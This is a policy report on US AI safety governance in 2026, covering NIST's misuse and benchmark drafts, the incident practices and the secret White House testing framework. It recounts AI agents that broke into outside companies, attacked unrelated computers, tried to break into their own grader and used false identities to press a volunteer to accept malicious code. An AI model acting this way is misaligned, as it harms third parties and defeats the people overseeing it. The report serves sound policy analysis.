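CAISSI and its partner agencies instead consulted members of Task Group 8 of the NIST SI Consortium on the incident practices of October 2026, according to Executive Gov. NIST set up the consortium of companies, universities and other organizations in 2024 to support the institute's work. Task Group 8 works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, so its members were well placed to say whether the advice would work in practice. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents in May.

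The agencies published the practices about five months after the workshop, apparently without a public draft. This was quicker than the process for the misuse draft, 800-1, and the subject was urgent because AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer. But a consortium's members can include the developers that the guidance is for. If a member persuaded the agencies to drop a recommendation, readers of the final text would have no way to know. Readers of 800-1 can at least compare two drafts, and NIST warned commenters that their submissions were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

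### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House's framework for testing advanced models before release came out of the least open of these processes. Unlike the other documents, it sets terms for the government's own tests, but it also tells developers what to provide and when. It stems from the executive order of June 2, 2026. Officials had considered a 90-day review before settling on up to 30 days, according to Mondaq.

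The order set a 60-day deadline for a classified process to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and for a voluntary framework for working with developers. It did not describe the framework as classified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explains that the framework also provides for "trusted partners", organizations that get access to a covered model before the public does.

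On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was finished. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive hacking abilities. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that the White House did not disclose the metrics or when companies would start.

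The next day several technology companies traveled to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called "the current draft of the proposal", so the text may not have been final. An article posted by the AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would be told the details. The framework initially covered only closed models, but the administration was already considering extending it to open ones, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

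Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. TechRadar also reported that the White House argued there were legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation secret. This argument is reasonable for the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train its model to pass or fail them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials.

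The case for withholding the procedure is weaker than the case for withholding the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the program works. In a September 9 letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the president to publish the framework, while accepting that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

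Publishing the text would not reveal how any model performed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. The public knows about participation from people who choose to disclose it, such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive".

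### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the program. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress. The order, however, describes the framework as voluntary.

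The two sides reached an agreement in September on what the government would look for. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details. Bot Mutiny is a small website, but its account is based on the government's letter and an index describing the withheld records. There are 30 of them, with 60 pages in total:

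- the seven-page framework, dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government identified as the record about legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The emails listed in the index run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The only record the government identified on legal authority is a draft from before the order was signed.

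The government gave several grounds for withholding the records, including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of advice to the president. The first is hard to reconcile with what an official said in August. FOIA's national security exemption protects only properly classified information, but Protect Democracy notes that the official implied the framework was unclassified and said this was no reason to share it with everyone. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been mistaken. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

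### Speed, expertise and scrutiny

| Document | Time taken | Who could contribute | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse draft (800-1) | Six months from first draft to second; no final version found | Anyone | Both drafts |
| Benchmark draft (800-2) | 60-day comment round; no final version found | Anyone | The draft |
| Incident practices | About five months from workshop to publication | Workshop participants and a consortium task group | The final text |
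| White House framework | About 60 days | Officials and selected companies | Almost nothing |

The two open processes have been the slowest, but consultation accounts for little of the delay. The comment rounds on the misuse draft lasted about 15 weeks in total, counting the first from the day the draft appeared. An institute could publish a draft, take comments for 45 days and still finish within six months if its superiors wanted the document.

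Closed processes give officials more expert information when the relevant facts are secret. A developer may tell officials in private how its model got around a safeguard, but it won't say so in a public comment that rivals and criminals can read. Intelligence agencies face the same problem with what they know about foreign hackers. Open rounds attract a wider range of people, including researchers who have no contract with a developer and aren't trying to please one.

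Secrecy also keeps useful information from people who work on safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that those evaluators can't tell whether the government's review would test for the same failure. The evaluators might duplicate the government's work or skip a test that each side assumes the other is running.

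Scrutiny matters more as a document's influence grows. Developers can ignore the misuse draft, so an uncaught mistake in it does little harm, but they may find the White House review harder to refuse. In June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide within ninety minutes. Mondaq's lawyers think taking part in the review could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declined would risk its reputation and attract attention from national security officials.

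In the second misuse draft, NIST advises developers to publish their methods in as much detail as is safe, and says they may need to share sensitive records only with the appropriate national security authorities. The White House could similarly publish the framework's procedures and its criteria for trusted partners while keeping the hacking tasks classified.

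## The case for voluntary guidance limited to what can be measured

Officials under both Biden and Trump have defended voluntary guidance. Biden's officials thought an office without regulatory powers could keep up with the technology and work closely with companies. Trump's wanted to avoid regulating an industry they hoped would grow. Industry groups and advocates of open models also accepted voluntary guidance in principle. But in their comments on NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse, they complained that it included recommendations that nobody yet knew how to follow, or that developers of open models could not follow at all.

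### Keeping up with the technology

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, argued for speed five days after the first draft came out, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she called the most advanced models "so new and so dynamic that we really need to be nimble", and gave this as a reason the institute wasn't a regulator. She said governments typically issue guidance and move on, but the institute would have to keep revising its guidance quickly. A law requiring a particular filter might still require it years after criminals had learned to get around it.

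The trade group SIIA (2024) had made a similar argument in June 2024 about NIST's general framework for AI risk. SIIA credited some of the framework's success to its flexibility, which matters most when a technology's effects are hard to foresee.

The institute hasn't moved as quickly as Kelly hoped, and it doesn't seem to have revised the misuse draft since January 2025. A law could also require developers to test for a danger but leave the choice of test to guidance that the institute updates. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger against rules about techniques than against rules about results.

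Flexibility also lets developers find their own ways to reduce risk. In the second draft, NIST says that "new practices are likely to be developed over time" and that the right approach may depend on a developer's size and resources. For example, one company might filter dangerous requests to a biology model, while another sells its model only to laboratories it has vetted. A fixed list of requirements could make the second company build a filter it doesn't need.

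The weakness is that the developer judges its own substitute. Scholars at Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, broadly supported the first draft and urged the AI safety institute to strengthen its guidance on third-party evaluations. That would partly address the weakness, because an outside evaluator could check whether a substitute works without anyone prescribing which one to use.

Kelly also argued that companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse, because a disaster would hold back the whole industry. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, compared AI to an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy. But the market gives companies less reason to prevent harm to strangers than to customers, and the victim of a phishing email probably isn't the chatbot's customer. Kelly didn't think the incentive was enough. When Allen asked why the government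 was needed, she cited the high stakes, the expertise of other agencies, and the lack of a common standard among laboratories.

### Sharing secrets with a body that can't punish

An institute needs information that companies normally keep private. Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) reported that Kelly was relying on companies to show "what's under the hood" of their next models, although her institute could only encourage them to do so. The argument for voluntary guidance is that a company will be more open with an institute that can't fine it over the findings.

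There is some evidence for this. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major American developer of frontier models was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

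It's less clear that companies take part because CAISI can't punish them. Other parts of the government can, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. It may have trusted CAISI because CAISI was separate from the Pentagon, or companies may be willing to share models even with a government that punishes them. Tom's Hardware notes that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. One day is too short to negotiate an agreement, but the companies may have wanted to show that voluntary testing was enough.

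The separation that may earn companies' trust has become less secure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI director after four days, amid reported White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff now also report to the White House, so a company in a dispute with officials there might hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards.

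Voluntary testing can also help buyers. An article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, argues that governments should give AI companies a financial incentive to make secure systems, and that a voluntary testing institution is the best way to provide one. It cites the US institute's finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had considerable security weaknesses, which let businesses know to take extra precautions. But the institute didn't need DeepSeek's consent, so the example is little evidence of whether an American company would let it publish equally bad results about its own model.

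### Only demonstrable risks

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's case was more political. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a May 2025 speech in which he said people want somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He promised to improve voluntary arrangements and said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it". A week later, the Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks".

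This focus keeps a small office from spending its budget on speculation, but a risk may become demonstrable only after it has hurt someone. Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that rogue AI agents had breached companies. The institute published its advice on autonomy, a subject Lutnick had left off his list, only afterward. It would be better to read "demonstrable" as including dangers that researchers can produce in a laboratory, such as an agent escaping a test environment, even if it hasn't broken into anyone's computers.

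Measurability also doesn't explain which subjects the institute covers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a nonprofit, called the misuse draft's narrow scope understandable but noted that it doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. Some kinds of bias are fairly easy to measure. A tester can give a hiring tool the same application under different names and count how often it recommends each applicant. Measuring how much a chatbot would help a terrorist make a virus is far harder, but the draft covers that risk.

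### When the methods don't exist

The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, accused NIST of ignoring its own warning that methods for managing misuse are immature. It said NIST correctly listed seven unsolved problems but then made recommendations as if they had been solved. For instance, NIST asked developers to assess threat profiles without explaining how to develop them or which to prioritize.

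SIIA (2024) added that a company has trouble setting a risk tolerance if it can't measure the risk. In the phishing example, a limit of 30 extra successful campaigns a year is of little use if the developer's estimate runs from 2 to 70. This difficulty was one reason SIIA asked NIST to label some practices "aspirational". Abbate and Lekas, who signed SIIA's letter, explained in an article that the label would separate recommendations that depend on future research from those that developers could reasonably carry out today.

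SIIA also wanted the label because lawmakers were starting to write NIST's guidance into law, and it gave Colorado's AI law as an example. If a legislature or regulator made every practice compulsory, a company could break the law by not doing something nobody knows how to do. With the label, lawmakers could at least see which practices those are.

The AI Alliance went further, saying that where no established procedure exists, NIST should recommend research into one instead of expecting developers to follow one.

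The trouble with both proposals is that some of the worst risks are among the hardest to measure. A company in a hurry would probably treat "aspirational" guidance as optional, and might spend its time on phishing, which it can count, and neglect biological weapons. Under NIST's margin of safety, by contrast, an estimate as wide as 2 to 70 campaigns is a reason for more caution.

NIST could say that a practice lacks a reliable method and also say what a developer should do until one exists, such as limiting access to the model. That would satisfy most of SIIA's request without suggesting that an unmeasured risk is small.

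SIIA also worried that people would expect developers to eliminate any possibility of harm, even though the draft refers to each organization's own risk tolerance. The second draft should reassure SIIA somewhat, because in it NIST says that following the practices can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

### Different risks, different models

Several commenters thought NIST had treated different things as if they were the same. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised the draft in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but asked NIST to distinguish predictable risks from risks that depend on context. It gave drug development as an example of the first and AI chatbots as an example of the second. A company that builds a model to design medicines can foresee that someone might use it to design poisons, but it's much harder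 to list in advance everything a person might do with a chatbot.

This distinction could help a developer decide where to look first, but it's difficult to apply to a foundation model because a single chatbot can help with both chemistry and fraud. The developer would have to sort uses rather than models, and it already does something similar when it writes a separate threat profile for each kind of misuse.

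The Center for Data Innovation also wanted NIST to address systems made up of several AI agents, in which misuse could spread from one agent to the next. Neither draft includes a practice for this.

SIIA wanted more attention to differences between the models themselves, including their architecture, training and openness. It described a range of access, from a fully closed model, to one that customers can retrain on the company's servers, to one whose weights, code and training data are public. Access matters because it determines which safeguards a user can remove. The case for architecture is weaker, because two models that give equally good instructions for making a nerve agent are about as dangerous as each other, however they work inside.

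### Who in the supply chain can act

The first draft was mainly for the company that trains a model. The AI Alliance, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all thought this put too much responsibility on one company. The AI Alliance explained that a business usually chooses an existing model, adapts it with its own data, adds safeguards and then monitors the result. Each step can create new risks and new chances to reduce them. The same task can also be harmless or dangerous depending on the use. A customer might use a model to summarize a restaurant's lunch menu or threats from a terrorist organization, and the original developer can't know which.

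The coalition asked NIST either to cover everyone involved or to reduce the burden on the first developer, who might otherwise have to "micromanage" other businesses. Stanford HAI agreed that developers aren't best placed to deal with every type of risk and wanted similar guidance for others. NIST added a section on other groups to the second draft, though most recommendations are still for the developer.

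This emphasis makes sense because only the developer can remove dangerous material from the data before training. The argument about later businesses also works only if a responsible business stands between the model and the criminal. When a criminal downloads an open model and runs it at home, there is no such business to add safeguards.

### The open-weight problem

The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, close accounts, improve its filters, or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people run, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing dangerous requests.

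| Practice | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team before release | Yes | Yes, ideally including attempts to retrain the model |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | Only until release |
| Train the model to refuse | Yes | Yes, but users can undo it |
| Filter requests and ban users | Yes | Only on copies that the developer hosts |
| Monitor misuse | Directly | Through public reports and hosting websites |
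| Withdraw a dangerous model | Yes | No, since copies remain |
| Pay people who find flaws | Yes | Yes, but old copies stay unfixed |

Jung (2024) put the objection most sharply in *Comments of TechFreedom*, which he wrote for that think tank. He called the first draft's practices on release "flatly hostile to open-source models". NIST had suggested safeguards such as limiting who can use a model and returning to an earlier version after misuse. Jung replied that limiting access defeats the purpose of an open model and that returning to an earlier version is impossible once people have the weights. He also thought the practices on theft didn't apply to open models, because people can already get them for free.

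He was right about recalling a model, but too quick to dismiss the risk of theft. A company that plans to publish its weights may find a serious danger during testing and change its mind, but by then a thief could already have a copy.

The AI Alliance was more accommodating. It accepted that open developers should red-team their models before release and train them to behave safely. It also recommended user guides, bug bounties and a way for people to report harmful output. It mainly objected to practices that require control over a model after release. It thought other businesses could often carry out these practices more easily.

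A developer's inability to follow these practices is part of the risk as well as an inconvenience. If monitoring is impossible after release, the tests before release have to be better. The inability to monitor copies is not a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that adds almost no danger, but it is a strong reason not to publish a model that could help a novice make a virus. NIST's second draft also mentions training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, which would help because such safeguards are copied along with the weights. But it cautions that the effectiveness of safeguards varies widely.

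Openness also has safety benefits. The AI Alliance points out that outsiders can study an open model and find weaknesses that closed models may share.

### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

Jung, the AI Alliance and the Chamber all wanted NIST to follow a report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published four days after the first draft. NTIA assessed the risks and benefits that open models add beyond those of closed models and other technology. Jung quoted the report as finding too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. He complained that NIST mentioned weighing the benefits only once, in a footnote on the last page.

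Jung called the two documents "irreconcilable", which is an exaggeration. NTIA advised the government on whether to restrict open models, while NIST advised developers on how to manage them. A government can decide not to restrict open models and still advise developers to be careful with them. NTIA also recommended that the government collect evidence and keep the option of restricting open weights.

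Counting only marginal risk can greatly change the result. If criminals could already download an equally good model, the 50 extra successes in the phishing example would fall to zero, even if the new model's safeguards were useless.

But small increases add up. Suppose ten developers release open models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by 0.05 percentage points. Each adds only five successes a year, well within a developer's limit of 30, but together they add 50. The harm to victims is the same as if a single model had added all 50.

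The comparison should also apply to benefits. If a nearly identical open model already exists, a new one adds little danger but probably also little innovation. The AI Alliance cites an estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to the world economy, but that figure is for AI as a whole, not for any one open release.

Scholars at Stanford HAI took a middle position. They wanted developers to remain free to release open models unless there was evidence of marginal risk, and they also wanted stronger outside evaluation. These requests depend on each other because small increases in risk are hard to detect, as in the phishing example, and a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has run a large enough test.

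### Where the critics disagree

Jung wanted NIST to publish separate guidance for open and closed models, with titles such as "NIST AI 800-1A-OPEN". The AI Alliance wanted guidance that didn't single out either kind, while the Center for Data Innovation wanted guidelines tailored to both. Separate documents would be easier to follow at first, but a developer that took NIST's suggestion to release a model in stages, first on its own servers and then as weights, would need both.

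The critics also wanted different amounts of detail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the first draft lacked the specific instructions on red teaming that President Biden's order had called for. The AI Alliance didn't want NIST to insist on specific methods, at least on transparency. SIIA asked for advice tailored to different types of model, but also for guidance that developers could apply consistently across systems. NIST would find it hard to satisfy all of them in one document.

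They disagreed most about disclosure. The Center for Data Innovation wanted a mechanism for reporting misuse after release. The Chamber supported keeping records but wanted NIST to clarify that companies didn't have to publish them. SIIA feared that published details could help attackers and expose companies to lawsuits.

SIIA's first fear is easier to answer than its fear of lawsuits, because the draft it was criticizing already let developers withhold details that would endanger the public or defeat a safeguard. If a company records a danger and releases the model anyway, the record could be used against it in court. The public would most want to see that same record, and a reporting system would probably need to offer companies some legal protection before many of them would contribute.

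## The case for broader guidance and binding duties

Industry groups thought NIST asked for too much in NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse. Other commenters thought it asked for too little. They said the guidance leaves out whole kinds of harm, such as accidents and discrimination, and is too weak on the harms it does cover, because developers set their own limits and can ignore the advice. In 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, some of the developers themselves asked for binding rules.

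### Accidents and biology

In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) praised the second draft but wanted more attention to accidents, which the draft covers in one sentence of its appendix on chemical and biological risk. Because far more people use models for good purposes than for bad, the center expects well-meaning users to cause a significant share of the harm. For example, a model might give a chemist instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

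The number of well-meaning users doesn't show how bad their accidents would be, and a terrorist will usually aim for more damage than a careless chemist causes. But intent matters much less for contagious diseases, because a virus spreads the same way whether someone released it deliberately or by accident.

The center also worried that the guidance could lead to dangerous experiments. A developer whose red team seems to have obtained instructions for making a virus might feel pressure to check them in a laboratory. NIST suggests safe substitutes, but the center wanted the agency to tell developers outright not to make dangerous pathogens as a test.

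Two further requests concerned what developers should test for. The first was to include extinct pathogens, such as smallpox and old strains of influenza. People have no natural immunity to them, and instructions for making them already exist, so a chatbot could help someone make them without inventing anything.

The second was specialized biological models, which can analyze or design genetic sequences. They could help someone create a worse virus than any in nature, but they are hard for non-experts to use. The center therefore wanted developers to test whether a general chatbot can guide a novice through using one. It also asked NIST to apply the guidance to the largest biological models, which it said already meet NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model. That is debatable, because the definition requires broad training data. NIST had already asked the public about these models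 separately, and the center was willing for 800-1 to refer to any resulting guidance.

### Discrimination and privacy

The Center for Democracy & Technology didn't want developers to neglect the risks NIST left out of its guidance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) argued that the guidance should cover bias because attackers can exploit it. For example, someone could destabilize a market by planting a bias in a model that banks rely on.

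EPIC's example is a good reason to treat planted bias as an attack, but it doesn't cover the more ordinary case of a hiring tool that ranks women lower without anyone intending it. That discrimination involves no misuse, so it needs a different argument.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups called for broader guidance in March 2026, when they commented on NIST AI 800-2, the draft on benchmarks. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the alliance applied the draft to a real problem. The alliance asked several language models to recommend houses to buyers and looked for racial bias and *steering*, the practice of directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. It concluded that evaluators make their most important decision at the start, when they choose what to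 measure. Evaluators who don't test for racial bias can follow every later practice in the draft and still miss the discrimination.

The coalition wanted evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and employment to look for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, for example by giving them different answers to identical requests. *Disparate impact* means that an apparently neutral rule harms one group more than others, as might happen if a model chose houses based on the buyer's current zip code.

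It also called for separate results for each group, because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose a model makes suitable recommendations to 95% of white buyers and 70% of Black buyers. If 80% of the buyers in the test are white, the overall score is 90%. But separate scores are less precise. In a test with 200 buyers, 40 would be Black, and the 95% confidence interval around their score would run from about 56% to 84%. Evaluators would need a larger or better balanced test to get a more precise estimate.

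Cost is the best objection to this proposal. A leading AI company can afford such tests, but a small lender that buys a chatbot may not be able to. Public benchmarks for these fields, which the coalition has asked NIST to help create, would reduce the cost but not remove it. NFHA found that staff had to read the raw data to catch made-up answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

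The coalition also wanted advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, which 800-2 doesn't give. NIST can't impose some of the coalition's other requests, such as "mandatory" assessment of discriminatory output, through voluntary guidance. The administration is unlikely to want them either, since it has told NIST to remove references to diversity from its general framework for AI risk.

The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that monitoring a chatbot for misuse can expose very personal conversations. It recommended methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information, which at least one major developer has begun to use. Such information could show that phishing requests are rising, but the developer has to identify a criminal's account to close it. A reasonable compromise would be to let staff read individual conversations only after an automated system has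 flagged them.

EPIC was also concerned that attackers can sometimes extract personal data that a model was trained on. It wanted red teams to test for this and NIST to address privacy under all seven objectives. Developers can add random noise to a model's weights to hide individual people's data, but EPIC acknowledged that this makes the model significantly less accurate.

### Agents that go beyond their task

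The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) suggested that NIST treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, like a disloyal employee. It warned that agents might drift from their assigned task and work together to get around controls. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents behaved very similarly. According to an outside investigation described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, they attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

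The Center for AI Policy asked for guidance on misalignment in 2024 and again in 2025, but the institute published its incident practices only in October 2026, after the breaches. In NIST's defense, the Institute for Security and Technology itself called the subject "underdeveloped", so early guidance might have been thin or wrong. But some useful precautions required no new science. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and someone could have caught the mistake by checking the connection.

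The October practices have gaps of their own, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents, so they offer little to the companies that agents break into. They also exclude agents that act on an attacker's hidden instructions. A security executive has an interest in finding gaps, but a company with a damaged database has the same problem whether or not an attacker directed the agent.

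Agents can also do damage by being unreliable. Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents that work at least 99.9% of the time, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). In the same consultation, Anthropic and Microsoft said the government's existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using authorized access.

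### Limits, outside testers and consequences

The second complaint is that the guidance is too weak, starting with its treatment of risk limits. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended first that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it, so that they can't choose a limit to suit the result. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* also asked for more specific advice on risk thresholds, and the Johns Hopkins center wanted NIST to link safeguards to levels of risk.

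Because estimates of harm can be very uncertain, a developer could instead set a limit on a test result. For example, it might decide in advance not to release a model if novices who use it do much better on a safe laboratory task than novices who don't. This limit would be easier to check, but it might be too high or too low. It can also be hard to change a number once many companies have adopted it.

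The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also asked how developers will know which safeguards work. It suggested adding groups to uplift studies, with each group using a version of the model that has different safeguards. In the phishing example, 2.0% of attempts might succeed without the model, 2.5% with an unprotected model and 2.2% with a protected one. The safeguards would then have stopped 60% of the extra successes, a share that a red team alone can't measure. However, detecting the difference between 2.5% and 2.2% with 80% probability would take about 40,000 attempts in each group. The method is more practical where a model makes a large difference to what people can do.

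Developers' own staff may also want reassuring test results. The Center for Democracy & Technology therefore wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles and design tests, as well as join red teams. It suggested including social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave. It recognized that developers have reasons to keep some information from outsiders, and recommended protections for secrets.

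The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. It also wanted them to report security incidents, not only confirmed misuse. Under the current wording, a company might not report a stolen model until someone had used it to do harm.

None of these groups asked NIST to punish anyone. EPIC came closest when it called for "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms". The Institute for Security and Technology thought companies would benefit from following the guidance voluntarily, for example through fewer lawsuits and a better chance of winning government contracts. It cited the consulting firm Bain's finding that companies with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work. But those companies may be better managed, so the figure doesn't show that NIST's practices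 would raise anyone's profits.

### Developers ask for rules

In June 2026, the month before the breaches became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He also gave a good account of the case against acting early. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and people rarely know what harm a technology will do until it has become hard to control. He explained that laws passed in 2023 and 2024 could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic decided to support only transparency rules.

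Amodei thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had changed this. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model for failing these tests, as aviation regulators can ground an airplane, but not for any other risk.

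His argument was strongest for cyberattacks. At the time, he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. By his standard of waiting until a danger is clear, rules on those risks could have been premature. The July breaches greatly strengthened the case for rules on loss of control.

OpenAI's September call for binding rules was less of a reversal than NDTV described in *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. On July 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already written in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that leading developers should face independent audits and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026). He wrote this six days before the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

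In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misalignment. If a model got past another organization's security and materially accessed or altered its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing.

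Recent delays in disclosure are a good argument for a binding duty to report incidents. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German website in the spring, and that company officials knew for weeks without telling the public. They may have had no legal duty to tell anyone, because no broad American law requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

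A duty to notify victims would still not cover failed attempts. In July, agents that the UK institute was testing took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Nobody was harmed, but other developers could learn a lot from the attempt. The article recommends a standard report for near misses that records the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, and how people contained it.

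### What compulsion could cost

Rules written in response to these incidents could fix the wrong problem. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases as one, because they had different causes and all happened during tests with weakened safeguards or permissive conditions. A law requiring stronger barriers around test environments would not have helped in the UK case, where the testers deliberately allowed internet access. This objection applies much less to incident reporting, because a developer can report what happened before anyone knows the remedy, and the reports would help lawmakers write better rules later.

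The usual objection about small companies also applies less to the developers' proposals than to the civil rights coalition's. Lehane would apply the federal rules only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. Critics close to the White House replied that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance, according to NDTV. The criticism has some merit, because a smaller rival would face the costs just as it began to catch up. Exempting small developers also conflicts with broader coverage, since a threshold based on computing power could exclude the specialized biological models that worry the Johns Hopkins center.

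In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These commercial interests are a reason for outsiders to write the rules, but they don't show that testing or reporting is a bad idea.

Binding duties could also make companies less open, as defenders of voluntary guidance argue. A developer that had to report every alarming test result might not look as hard for problems. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing companies for hiding incidents rather than for having them. Requiring outside testing would also help, because the developer would no longer decide how hard to look. But testers depend on engineers who willingly explain how a model works, and a law can't easily create that willingness.

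In his September essay, Amodei proposed that, as a first step, each leading company voluntarily give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it follows its own safety practices. He did not want to wait for Congress because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would see much more than someone who tests only a finished model, but without a law the company could still end their access.

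More than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large AI models, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. President Trump still opposes what he calls "overly burdensome regulation", but his administration's Super Intelligence Force has told companies that reporting incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not specify how the government would check compliance or what penalties would apply.

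A law would give such a duty more force, but Trump could veto it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favors much stricter rules, sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting could win enough votes in the new Congress to override a veto. He thinks broader rules are less likely to win that many votes.

### Three questions of fact

The two camps partly disagree about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster progress. They also disagree about three facts.

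The case for both binding duties and broader guidance depends on whether the recommended tests measure the risk. If a test shows fairly reliably what a criminal could do with a model, there is a strong case for making every leading developer run it. If it doesn't, a law could force companies to pay for tests that give false reassurance. Similarly, broader guidance that recommends a poor test of discrimination could help a company defend a biased product.

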